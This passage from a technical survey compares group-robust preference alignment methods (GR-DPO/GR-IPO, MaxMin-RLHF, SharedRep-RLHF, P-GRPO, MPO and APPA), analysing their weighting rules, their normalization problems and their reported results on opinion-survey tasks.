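| Difficulty only | Identical to ordinary training | Lower worst-group loss |
| Size and difficulty | Corrects only for size | Lowest worst-group loss, by a clear margin |

The second row is the paper's clearest evidence for adapting the weights, because inverse-size weights have nothing to correct there.

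Ramesh and colleagues repeated the simulations with two other ways of describing the answers to the model. One leaves out the group, although the groups still have different rewards, so it tests a shared policy. The results there were less uniform. GR-DPO still did best on the worst group's reward error, which is the reward a group loses when the model picks the wrong answer. GR-IPO also lowered the worst-group loss, but its reward error was higher than ordinary IPO's whenever the groups differed in difficulty. The researchers attribute this to overfitting. A lower worst-group loss therefore doesn't guarantee better answers for the worst-served group, which matters for the country experiment because it used GR-IPO.

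### Five countries

To test the method on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on GlobalOpinionQA. Each prompt began "Opinion of people in", followed by the country's name, the survey question and the lettered options, and the model had to answer with a letter. The researchers first gave the model one pass of supervised training on each country's most popular option. They then trained it with either IPO or GR-IPO, using that option as the preferred answer in every comparison. They used 80% of the items for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

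GR-IPO did better than IPO on the worst-served country, in both loss and accuracy, and it narrowed the gap between countries. The paper reports these results only as plots, averaged over five runs. For both methods, the worst country's test loss is between about 1,600 and 2,000, and the model ranks roughly 70 to 75% of that country's pairs correctly, so the gain in accuracy is probably a few percentage points. With about 71 test questions for Japan and 31 for China, that is a few questions per run.

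The changes in the weights are more informative. The plots number the countries instead of naming them, so the last column is based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order in which the paper lists the countries.

| Country | Items | Share of the data | Group weight during GR-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% | Fell |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% | Rose |
| India | 376 | 15% | Fell |
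| China | 309 | 12% | Fell |
| Japan | 712 | 28% | Rose |

Japan had the most data and the highest loss. Importance sampling would have cut Japan's influence from 28% to 20% and raised China's from 12% to 20%, although the model was doing comparatively well on China. Ramesh and colleagues trace the problem to the base model. After the supervised stage and before preference training, it already ranked the options worst for the two countries that later gained weight.

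A later experiment also suggests that equal amounts of data don't produce equal results. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, used DPO to adapt four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, to 13 American demographic groups, again with each group's most popular answer as the winner. Within a category, such as income or gender, every group's training data had the same questions and the same number of pairs. The models matched every group better after training, but the gap between the best- and worst-served groups widened in all five categories, though for education and income the widening could be due to chance. On politics, Democrats started ahead of Republicans and gained more, which roughly doubled the gap. Each group had its own copy of the model, so competition between groups can't explain the difference.

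It is less certain how much of the gain in the country experiment came from the adaptive weights. The experiment compared GR-IPO only with ordinary IPO, and no run used importance sampling. GR-IPO also trained with twice the learning rate, and its schedule responded to the worst-group validation loss, while IPO's responded to the average. The researchers tuned each method separately, which is reasonable, but it means that the methods differed in more than their weights.

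The larger limitation is that the prompt always identified the country, so the weights could speed up learning for Egypt and Japan but were never tested on conflicting preferences for the same prompt. The task was also closer to predicting poll results than to satisfying a user. A model can correctly report what most people in Egypt think about a religious question and still give an Egyptian user an unwelcome answer when the prompt doesn't mention Egypt.

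### When the method is worth using

Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn. The weights then stay close to equal, and GR-DPO is little more than DPO with extra steps. They also warn that worst-group methods often make the average or the best-served group worse. For developers who can't accept that, they offer a compromise that mixes the adaptive weight $\alpha_g$ with a fixed weight $\mu_g$:

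$$\text{effective weight of } g=(1-\chi)\,\mu_g+\chi\,\alpha_g$$

At $\chi=1$ this is the full method, and at $\chi=0$ with equal $\mu_g$ it is importance sampling. Between these values, the fixed part limits how far the weights can move. With five groups, equal $\mu_g$ and $\chi=0.5$, every group's effective weight stays between 0.1 and 0.6. In the simulation with unequal sizes and difficulty, raising $\chi$ from 0 to 1 lowered the worst-group loss and raised the average loss. The researchers leave open how to choose $\chi$, and an experiment probably could not settle it, because the choice depends on how much average quality a developer should give up for the worst-served group.

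Without such a limit, the weights can end up on a single group. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper with the same first author that uses GRPO in the usual sense, tested a strict worst-case rule while training models on several kinds of reasoning puzzle. Nearly all the weight went to whichever task was worst, shifting when another fell behind, and one task got almost no weight for most of the run. In the country experiment, the weights stayed between roughly 0.1 and 0.4. A cautious schedule probably helped. Whenever 4,000 steps passed without progress on the worst group, the trainer cut the learning rate by a factor of ten and halved $\eta$.

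The method also requires known groups with stable preferences. *TPO* (2026) notes that this kind of objective protects against a change in the mix of groups but treats the preferences within each group as fixed. If opinion in Japan shifts after the survey, a worst-group guarantee for Japan covers only the old opinions.

### Divided groups and the loss that training can't remove

Raw loss has a more basic problem as a signal: disagreement within a group limits how low its loss can go, just as mislabeled examples do. If a share $p$ of a group prefers A to B, the best possible prediction is $p$ itself, and the loss that remains is

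$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

For the squared loss, the corresponding minimum is $4p(1-p)$ times the square of the target gap.

| Split within the group | Lowest log loss (GR-DPO) | Lowest squared loss at β = 0.01 (GR-IPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0.69 | 2,500 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.67 | 2,400 |
| 80 to 20 | 0.50 | 1,600 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.33 | 900 |
| 100 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

A GR-IPO loss of 1,600 could therefore come from a group whose members agree but whose preferences the model fits poorly, or from a group split 80 to 20 whose preferences the model already predicts perfectly.

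If a group-conditioned policy perfectly predicts the preference splits of two groups, one 60 to 40 and the other 90 to 10, their log losses still differ by 0.35. This gap keeps shifting weight to the more evenly split group, although no update can reduce that group's loss any further.

The model can end up fitting the united group poorly if this happens before it has learned that group's preferences. The worst-group loss can't fall below 0.67, so reducing the united group's loss below that level doesn't improve the objective. A model that assigns a probability of only 52% to the option preferred by 90% of the united group has a loss of 0.66 on that group. Under the GR-DPO objective, this model is as good as one that predicts both groups perfectly.

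When the groups share a policy, the same signal changes the answer itself. Suppose that 60% of the divided group prefers A, 90% of the united group prefers B, and the model must give both groups the same answer. With equal weights, support for A is 35%, so the model learns to favor B. The worst-group objective instead gives the divided group 80% of the weight, which raises support for A to 50%, so the model learns no preference. This result is hard to justify even on behalf of the worst-off, because answering B satisfies 40% of the divided group and 90% of the united group, while answering A satisfies 60% and 10%.

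Work outside preference training has found the same bias. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) constructs a case with one clean and one noisy data source. Minimizing the worst loss led to a choice 0.21 worse than the best achievable on one source, compared with 0.03 when minimizing the worst shortfall from the best achievable. In simulations, *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) found that group DRO moved towards the noisier groups as the difference in noise grew, while the three comparison methods did not. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (Konti, Tschand and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical version, in which patients with uninformative test results keep a high loss however well the model learns. The paper uses excess loss as the signal instead.

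Neither experiment by Ramesh and colleagues could reveal the problem. In the simulations, the answer with the higher reward always won, however small the difference. In the country data, the most popular option always won, so a country that split 60 to 40 looked unanimous. In both cases, a model with enough capacity could in principle bring every group's training loss to zero, so a high loss did mean that there was more to learn. The paper's stated goal is to match each country's full distribution of answers, but its training pairs keep only the top option.

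The discarded information is available. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) evaluates models on 28,763 combinations of country and question from the same dataset, each with the full distribution of answers. But training on these distributions would bring back the disagreement within each group, which DPO handles poorly. When *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) trained two small models on conflicting preferences, the models increasingly favored the majority's answers, and their margins on the minority's preferred answers started below zero and kept falling. Ordinary preference data contain this kind of disagreement because they come from individual raters. A developer who applied GR-DPO to them could not assume that the group with the highest loss is the one the model has neglected.

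## MaxMin-RLHF: training on the worst-served group at each step

MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) adjusts the group weights according to reward instead of loss. A group's reward estimates how much the group would like the model's current answers. Each training step tries to improve those answers for the group with the lowest average reward and ignores the other groups. All groups share one policy, so their preferences can conflict directly.

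### What the theorem about single reward models proves

The method starts from a theorem about the error that pooling introduces. In the earlier 80/20 example, the pooled prediction of 0.8 for A is off by 0.2 for the majority and by 0.8 for the minority. With two groups, the error for group $u$ is $(1-\eta_u)$ times the distance between the groups' preferences, where $\eta_u$ is the group's share of the feedback.

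Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to several groups and trace the error through to the trained policy. For the group with the most distinctive preferences, they derive

$$\text{gap}_u\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda}{64\,\beta^2 L}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{D^2}$$

The gap is the difference, on group $u$'s own objective, between a policy trained for that group alone and the policy trained on pooled feedback. $\epsilon$ measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than any remaining group is, and $\lambda$, $L$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the models. The last step of the published proof squares the denominator of an earlier bound but not its numerator. Squaring both turns $\epsilon(1-\eta_u)$ into $\epsilon^2(1-\eta_u)^2$, which is smaller but still positive, so the main conclusion still holds.

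The paper calls this an impossibility result, but its scope is narrow. When groups disagree, no single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, can match a tailored policy for every group. The theorem shows that pooling disadvantages distinctive groups, but not which compromise would be better.

Pooling also doesn't always favor the majority's first choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a Bradley-Terry reward model with unlimited data and flexibility ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank four answers A, C, D, B, and 40% rank them B, C, D, A. C beats a randomly drawn alternative 67% of the time and A does so 60% of the time, so C ranks first even though it is everyone's second choice. If A and B are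 the only answers, the majority's choice, A, ranks first.

### One reward model for each group

If the comparisons carry group labels, the developer can train a separate reward model on each group's data. If they don't, MaxMin-RLHF infers the groups with a version of expectation-maximization, a standard method for sorting unlabeled data. The developer chooses the number of groups, starts with that many reward models and repeats two operations:

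1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes all of that person's recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.

A few choices can be enough to assign a person to a preference group. If one model gives each of a person's ten choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.5, the ten choices together are about 29 times more probable under the first model.

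Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users, split evenly between two groups. GPT-4 made the users' choices, following a different instruction for each group. In one test, one group wanted answers an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. After four rounds, the procedure had placed every user in the correct group. Real people are unlikely to separate so cleanly, and someone with mixed views would still count entirely towards one group.

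### All the weight on one group

With the reward models in place, training aims for

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

At each step, the trainer estimates every group's average reward under the current policy and picks the group with the lowest. It then updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, using only that group's reward and the KL penalty.

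Training only on the worst-served group is the most extreme form of adaptive weighting, because that group has a weight of one and all the others have zero. The selected group can change at every step. Suppose group 1's reward is the share of answers that are A, and group 2's is the share that are B. If 52% of answers are A, group 2 is worse off and the next update favors B. If each update moves the share by five points, A's share falls to 47%, and the next update favors A and returns it to 52%. Over many steps, each group gets about half of the updates, so the model stays near an even compromise, but the final version depends on when training stops. Sampling noise can also change which group is selected, since the trainer estimates the rewards from a limited number of answers. Gradual weight updates like those in group DRO would reduce both kinds of switching.

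### The ethical case for the worst-off rule, and against it

Chakraborty and colleagues briefly justify the MaxMin rule by citing the egalitarian rule, under which society should make the lowest individual utility as high as possible. The economist Amartya Sen discusses the egalitarian rule in his work on social choice, the study of how to combine individual preferences into collective decisions.

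The rule's main appeal here is that a majority can't win through numbers alone. If the eighty became eight hundred, the objective would stay the same. This makes sense if a group's share of the feedback mostly reflects whom the developer happened to recruit.

The strongest objection is that the rule accepts any loss to others in return for the smallest gain to the worst-off. Suppose one policy gives two groups rewards of 0.90 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.32 and 0.31. The first has the higher sum (1.20 against 0.63) and the higher product (0.27 against 0.10), but the rule picks the second, so one group loses 0.58 for the other to gain 0.01. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats the sum, the product (known as Nash welfare) and the minimum as members of one family of welfare functions. Comparison data can show what each group wants, but it can't settle which of these functions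 to use, because that is an ethical decision.

Because MaxMin-RLHF ignores group size, its result depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups. If the developer makes a dissatisfied tenth of a large group into a separate group, every update can go toward serving that tenth. If no available answer would satisfy a group, training can focus on it indefinitely. The rule is probably easiest to defend when there are a few well-established groups and helping the worst-off does the others little harm.

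### Results with simulated users

The small experiment trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to write movie reviews. In the training data, 80% of the preferences favored positive reviews and 20% favored short ones. A policy trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews but didn't keep them short. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. These preferences were easy to reconcile because a short, positive review satisfies both groups.

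The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with opposite instructions. As the ratio of majority to minority users rose from 1:1 to 10:1, a pooled reward model's accuracy on the minority's choices fell from 70% to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the majority's choices rose from 67% to 72%.

Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare their answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent. Group A is the majority in the 10:1 data.

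| Preferences of A and B | MaxMin, A | MaxMin, B | Pooled 1:1, A | Pooled 1:1, B | Pooled 10:1, A | Pooled 10:1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary or PhD level | 57.5 | 60.0 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 45.1 |
| Concise or informative | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly or unfriendly | 57.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 | 52.6 | 56.0 | 45.0 |

Compared with the 10:1 policy, MaxMin-RLHF gained 10 to 15 points for the minority with no apparent loss for the majority. However, its reward models appear to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so the 1:1 columns are the fairer comparison. The gain for group B in that comparison is only two to eight points. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about seven points.

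One policy also beat the original model by two contradictory standards, which is odd because an answer can't be both easy for a child and accessible only to specialists. Some of the gain is therefore probably a general improvement in quality, and it is weak evidence of how the method balances preferences that really conflict.

### Who counts as worst off depends on the normalization

To find the group with the lowest average reward, the trainer must compare rewards from separately trained reward models. The Bradley-Terry model gives no basis for this comparison, because it uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 3 to every reward in one group's model leaves all of its preference predictions unchanged but can change which group has the lowest average.

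Suppose group 1's reward model gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 0, while group 2's gives A a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1. The policy currently answers A 70% of the time. The last column shows the share of A answers that maximizes the lower of the two groups' average rewards, ignoring the KL penalty.

| Version of the rewards | Group 1: A, B | Group 2: A, B | Current averages | Worst off now | Best share of A |
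|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.4 and 0.3 | Group 2 | 33% |
| 3 added for group 2 | 2, 0 | 3, 4 | 1.4 and 3.3 | Group 1 | 100% |
| Both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | Group 2 | 50% |

The first two rows describe identical preferences, so the comparisons cannot be used to distinguish them. The published MaxMin-RLHF algorithm has no normalization step.

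Rescaling all scores to between 0 and 1, as APPA does, removes the arbitrary constant but adds the ethical assumption that the gap between the best and worst answers is equally important to every group. Without rescaling, that gap depends on how consistently a group chooses. A group that prefers A to B 95% of the time gets a reward gap of 2.9, and one that prefers it 60% of the time gets a gap of 0.4, however much either group cares about the outcome.

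Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, connect this with an old doubt in economics and moral philosophy about whether anyone can compare utility between people. They also demonstrate the problem in a simulation where ten agents with rewards on different scales must share one policy for inspecting warehouses. They rescaled each agent's result to run from 0 to 1 and measured inequality with the Gini index, where 0 means perfect equality. The worst-off rule scored 0.21, about the same as maximizing the sum (0.20), while a rule based only on how each agent ranks the possible policies scored 0.06. The worst-off rule had to use the unscaled rewards, so the comparison was bound to disadvantage it, but a developer with unnormalized reward models would be in the same position.

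### When the worst-off group is also small

Another weakness of training a separate reward model for each group is that a small group supplies little data to learn from. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the movie-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the minority's score fell as its share shrank, and it came close to the majority's score only at a share of around 20%.

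The error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons used to train it. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with the full dataset. So even if the rule for choosing the worst-off group is sound, the model may be trained to maximize a badly wrong estimate of that group's reward.

SharedRep-RLHF therefore learns part of the reward model from all groups. A shared layer extracts a small number of features, such as brevity or correctness, and each group has its own weights on those features. The policy step still optimizes for the group with the lowest reward, but it first subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the reward estimates, so the policy gains less reward from exploiting errors in them.

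Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on movie reviews and grade-school math problems. For the reviews, the majority wanted brevity, and the minority wanted a mix weighted 70% toward positivity and 30% toward brevity. For the math, the majority cared mostly about brevity and the minority mostly about explanations that use guiding questions, though both gave some weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score.

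| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Math, MaxMin | Math, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was very small. On the math problems, it did slightly worse when the minority made up 15% or more of the data, perhaps because a group with enough data gains less from features that mostly reflect the majority. The tests also suited the method, because every pair of groups was designed to have a preference in common. Both policies were small, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the tests used formulas instead of people.

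SharedRep-RLHF doesn't settle how to compare rewards across groups. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that Bradley-Terry leaves a separate unknown constant in each group's reward, and they rely on a restricted form of reward function to make comparisons meaningful. They also state that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy spreads its answers most evenly. This can't be true under every normalization, because adding a constant to a group's reward can change which group has the lowest reward but never changes a group's ideal policy. Where it does hold, a group whose members disagree would tend to count as worst off, because its small reward gaps make its ideal policy evenly spread. A divided group similarly keeps a high loss under GR-DPO.

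### Comparing each group with its own past

One way around the problem is to avoid comparing groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) does this by modifying the reinforcement-learning algorithm usually called GRPO. Standard GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and scores each one, then subtracts the batch's average score and divides by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update encourages or discourages each answer. The "group" in the name is this batch of answers, not a group of people.

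The personalized version, P-GRPO, uses the reward history of the preference group instead:

$$\text{advantage of answer } i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

Here $R_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards recorded so far for preference group $p$. Adding a constant to all of the group's rewards or doubling them doesn't change the advantage, because the recorded rewards change in the same way.

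If answers either pass or fail, P-GRPO gives a new pass an advantage of 3.0 in a group where 10% of answers have passed so far, and 0.33 in a group where 90% have. Standard GRPO gets no learning signal from a batch in which every answer fails, because every score equals the batch average, but P-GRPO still discourages those answers slightly. The paper's own pass-or-fail example is less convincing. It shows that standard GRPO gives stronger updates on average to groups with moderate pass rates, but P-GRPO has exactly the same imbalance when the calculation is repeated with each group's historical pass rate.

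The main test used ratings from about 6,000 users of MovieLens, a movie recommendation site. An 8-billion-parameter model had to pick the next movie a user watched, with users sorted into clusters by age, gender and occupation.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Batch statistics kept separately for each cluster | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
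| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO raised accuracy by almost four points but narrowed the gap by only about one point. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, so the groups have to be meaningful. The prompt describes the user, so P-GRPO trains a group-conditioned policy, and the task has a correct answer for each user. The method puts the groups' learning signals on a common scale, but it cannot identify the worst-off group or resolve conflicts between groups that want different answers to the same prompt.

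### Combining separately trained models

A third method keeps the worst-off objective but postpones the compromise until after training. In *MPO* (2025), Wang, Gui and colleagues train one policy $\pi_k$ for each preference, for example with DPO, and then multiply the policies' probabilities together:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\prod_k \pi_k(y\mid x)^{\alpha_k}$$

The weights $\alpha_k$ sum to one. An answer that any heavily weighted policy makes very unlikely stays unlikely in the combination. If two policies give an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.0001, their equally weighted product is about 0.007 before rescaling, compared with a plain average of about 0.25. The product therefore favors answers acceptable to everyone, where such answers exist.

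Wang, Gui and colleagues point out that without normalization, a reward model that gives every answer a lower score than the other models do would largely determine the result. They replace each reward with the DPO score $s(y)$ of the policy trained on that preference alone, which cancels any constant in the original reward. In the two-group example, with an even reference policy and $\beta=1$, the compromise policy under this normalization produces A about 60% of the time. That differs from both the 33% and the 50% in the table, so removing the arbitrary constant still leaves a choice about scale.

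The weights start equal and are then updated with the multiplicative weights method. A preference loses weight if the combined policy's answers already score well under it. The final weights are the average over all steps, which avoids the sudden switches of MaxMin-RLHF and gives a fixed set of weights for later use. For a model balancing positive and short movie reviews, the weight on positivity settled at 0.386, and none of the six other weights tested between 0 and 1 did better on the worst-off objective.

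A larger test used preferences for helpful, harmless and humorous answers, which represent goals more than groups of people. The policies had 7 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared their answers with the original model's. With a weak KL penalty, the lowest of the three win rates was 46.3% for MPO and 44.6% for MaxMin-RLHF. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 53.1% and 46.1%, while a policy trained only to be helpful had a lowest win rate of 47.6%. MaxMin-RLHF therefore did worse than this simple alternative on the measure it is meant to maximize. Part of the shortfall could be because MaxMin-RLHF learned from ready-made reward models that may not have matched the judges' standards.

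MPO avoids repeated reinforcement learning, but it requires keeping all the separate policies in memory and finding the weights again whenever a preference is added. With the weak penalty, the weight on humor fell almost to zero because the policy trained to be harmless was already humorous enough.

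## APPA: weights set by each group's reward history

APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment) bases each group's weight on how well the model has recently served that group. It keeps every weight above zero, whereas MaxMin-RLHF gives one group all the weight at each step. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, December 2025) introduced the rule and tested it on one small model. In April 2026, Srewa and colleagues published a revised version under the name APPA and tested it on three models. In both papers, all the groups share one policy.

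### One training step

APPA uses federated learning, in which participants help to train a model without handing over their data. A central server repeats four operations:

1. The model answers a batch of survey questions, and the server sends the answers to every group.
2. Each group scores every answer from 0 to 1 and returns only the scores.
3. The server combines the groups' scores for each answer into one reward, using the current weights, and updates the model with PPO and a KL penalty.
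4. The server adds each group's average score in this batch to the group's running history.

If $\bar r_g$ is group $g$'s average score in the newest batch, the history $h_g$ and the next weight $\alpha_g$ are

$$h_g \leftarrow 0.8\,h_g+0.2\,\bar r_g,\qquad \alpha_g=\frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_k e^{(1-h_k)/T}},\qquad T=0.1$$

The second formula is a softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. It uses $1-h_g$, so a group with a low reward history gets a high weight. The temperature $T$ determines how large a difference in history has to be to change the weights noticeably.

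The scores come from the predictor in *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), a small network that reads some of a group's known survey answers and predicts how the group's members would split on another question. Each group trains a copy on its own data, and the server averages the copies, weighting each by the size of the group's dataset. These fixed weights therefore affect the rewards before APPA applies its adaptive weights to them.

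The groups' data are only partly private. The server has access to the model's answers and to how closely each one matched the group's predicted split, so it could calculate the split from several different answers to the same question. This hardly matters for published opinion polls, but it could matter for more sensitive preferences.

### Three histories and their weights

Suppose three groups have histories of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and their newest scores happen to equal their histories.

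| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Weight | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Share of the gradient | 3% | 8% | 89% |

Each 0.1 difference between two groups' histories multiplies the ratio of their weights by $e$, or about 2.7. Group C is 0.3 behind group A, so it has 20 times A's weight. If there are only two groups and their histories differ by 0.02, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. APPA can therefore behave almost like the worst-off rule when the groups' scores are very unequal, and almost like a plain average when they are close. Srewa and colleagues used the same temperature and a decay of 0.8 in every experiment in the second paper, and left the search for better values to future work.

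Every group's reward history starts at zero, so the first step uses equal weights. The histories then diverge gradually, and after ten steps they reflect about 90% of a lasting reward gap between two groups.

Because APPA averages each group's past rewards instead of summing them, a gap that never closes has a limited effect on the weights. A constant gap of 0.28 in reward would give the lower group 16 times the weight of the other, and the ratio would stay at 16, whereas under group DRO a constant gap in loss shifts more weight at every step. This makes APPA safer when a group's scores are low for reasons that training can't change, though the group still keeps its extra weight until training ends.

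### Combining the scores

APPA's formula for combining scores adapts one from Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Their rule, alpha aggregation, merges the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_N$ of $N$ people into

$$\text{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i} e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

The developer chooses a number $\alpha$ before training. The result approaches the plain average as $\alpha$ nears 0. Very negative values move it toward the lowest reward, and very positive values toward the highest. Park and colleagues derived this family of formulas from axioms such as symmetry, which requires that the result stay the same if two people swap rewards.

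APPA replaces the single $\alpha$ with the group weights and drops the factor in front:

$$\text{reward}=\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_g e^{\alpha_g r_g}\Big)$$

This deliberately gives up symmetry so that some groups count more than others. As a side effect, it also works against the method's aim, because the weights are always positive, and positive values of $\alpha$ belong to the half of Park and colleagues' family that leans towards the highest reward.

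Suppose two groups have equal histories, so each has a weight of 0.5. An answer that both groups score at 0.5 gets a combined reward of 0.25. An answer that one group scores at 0.9 and the other at 0.1 gets 0.27, so the update favors the unequal answer even though the average score is the same. Alpha aggregation with $\alpha=-1$ would favor the equal answer, giving it 0.50 and the unequal one 0.42.

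The effect is small and shrinks as the number of groups grows, because each weight is then close to zero and the formula is nearly a weighted sum. When the groups' histories differ substantially, the weights have a larger effect. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that the group with the lowest history doesn't necessarily have the most influence on every answer. Neither paper tests a simple weighted average of the scores, which would avoid the problem, or a moderate fixed value such as $\alpha=-1$, which would show whether permanently favouring badly served groups works as well as changing the weights.

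### The fairness index and its threshold

The server doesn't always use the adaptive formula. It first computes a fairness index, and if the groups' scores are similar enough, it takes a plain average instead. For each question, the index compares the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the groups' scores with their mean $\mu$:

$$FI=\frac{1}{1+(\sigma/\mu)^2}$$

The server averages this over all questions in the batch. A value of 1 means that the groups agreed on the score for every answer.

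Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed the index in *A Quantitative Measure of Fairness and Discrimination for Resource Allocation* to measure how evenly computer systems share resources. If one of ten users gets everything, the index is 0.1. Resources have a natural zero, but similarity to a survey result doesn't, and the choice of zero affects the index. Scores of 0.2 and 0.4 give an index of 0.90, while 0.6 and 0.8 give 0.98, although the gap is the same. The index can therefore rise just because the model has improved equally for every group.

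The first paper set the threshold at 0.9. Two groups have an index of 0.9 when one scores twice as high as the other, so the server treated quite large differences as fair. The three groups in the table above have an index of 0.97, so the first version of the rule would have given them equal weights.

The threshold probably kept the adaptive formula from running in some of the first paper's experiments. Before reinforcement learning, the model already scored 0.98 and 0.97 on two of the measures used as rewards. When Srewa and colleagues used the second measure, cosine similarity, as the reward, adaptive weighting and plain averaging gave the same results on several measures. On one ranking measure, for example, both scored 0.19 for the worst-served country, while the minimum rule scored 0.21.

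The second paper raised the threshold to 0.99, which two groups reach when one scores about 22% higher than the other. On GlobalOpinionQA's distribution task, untrained models already had an index of about 0.94, so the old threshold would have switched the method off from the start. Srewa and colleagues chose 0.99 for a practical reason, to keep the adaptive formula active for most of training, but this doesn't explain why groups should stop needing extra weight at a 22% difference.

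The switch is also abrupt. If two groups average 0.88 and 0.72, the index is almost exactly 0.99. The second group has five times the weight of the first just below the threshold and the same weight just above it.

It isn't clear how the index then rose so far. In the experiments that reward the model for matching each country's split of opinion, APPA finished above 0.999, while training with a plain average throughout finished at about 0.97. Both methods use the same formula above 0.99, so something other than the weights must have mattered between 0.99 and 0.999. Knowing when the server switched formulas would help to explain this, but the paper doesn't report it.

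### Results on three small models

The second paper used Google's Gemma-2-2B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B, which have 2, 3 and 0.6 billion parameters. The groups were countries for GlobalOpinionQA and American demographic groups for OpinionQA. In the distribution task, the model wrote a share for each option, such as 0.65, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. In the ranking task, it put the options in order. The prompt asked what "a typical group" would choose and did not name a specific group.

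Before reinforcement learning, Srewa and colleagues gave each model supervised training on the most common answer across all groups. They then compared APPA with a plain average and a minimum rule. The minimum rule takes the lowest score on each answer separately, according to the first paper, whereas MaxMin-RLHF finds the group with the lowest average.

The table shows the score of the worst-served group on held-out questions, where 1 would be a perfect match.

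| Task and model | Untrained | After supervised training | Average | Minimum | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA distribution, Gemma | 0.672 | 0.779 | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.843 |
| GlobalOpinionQA distribution, Llama | 0.659 | 0.781 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.834 |
| GlobalOpinionQA distribution, Qwen | 0.723 | 0.724 | 0.706 | 0.786 | 0.809 |
| OpinionQA distribution, Gemma | 0.658 | 0.714 | 0.823 | 0.828 | 0.842 |
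| OpinionQA distribution, Llama | 0.561 | 0.601 | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.841 |
| GlobalOpinionQA ranking, Gemma | 0.434 | 0.329 | 0.359 | 0.420 | 0.461 |
| GlobalOpinionQA ranking, Llama | 0.351 | 0.450 | 0.417 | 0.431 | 0.487 |
| GlobalOpinionQA ranking, Qwen | 0.277 | 0.351 | 0.353 | 0.409 | 0.429 |
| OpinionQA ranking, Gemma | 0.255 | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.312 | 0.315 |
| OpinionQA ranking, Llama | 0.231 | 0.253 | 0.270 | 0.294 | 0.285 |
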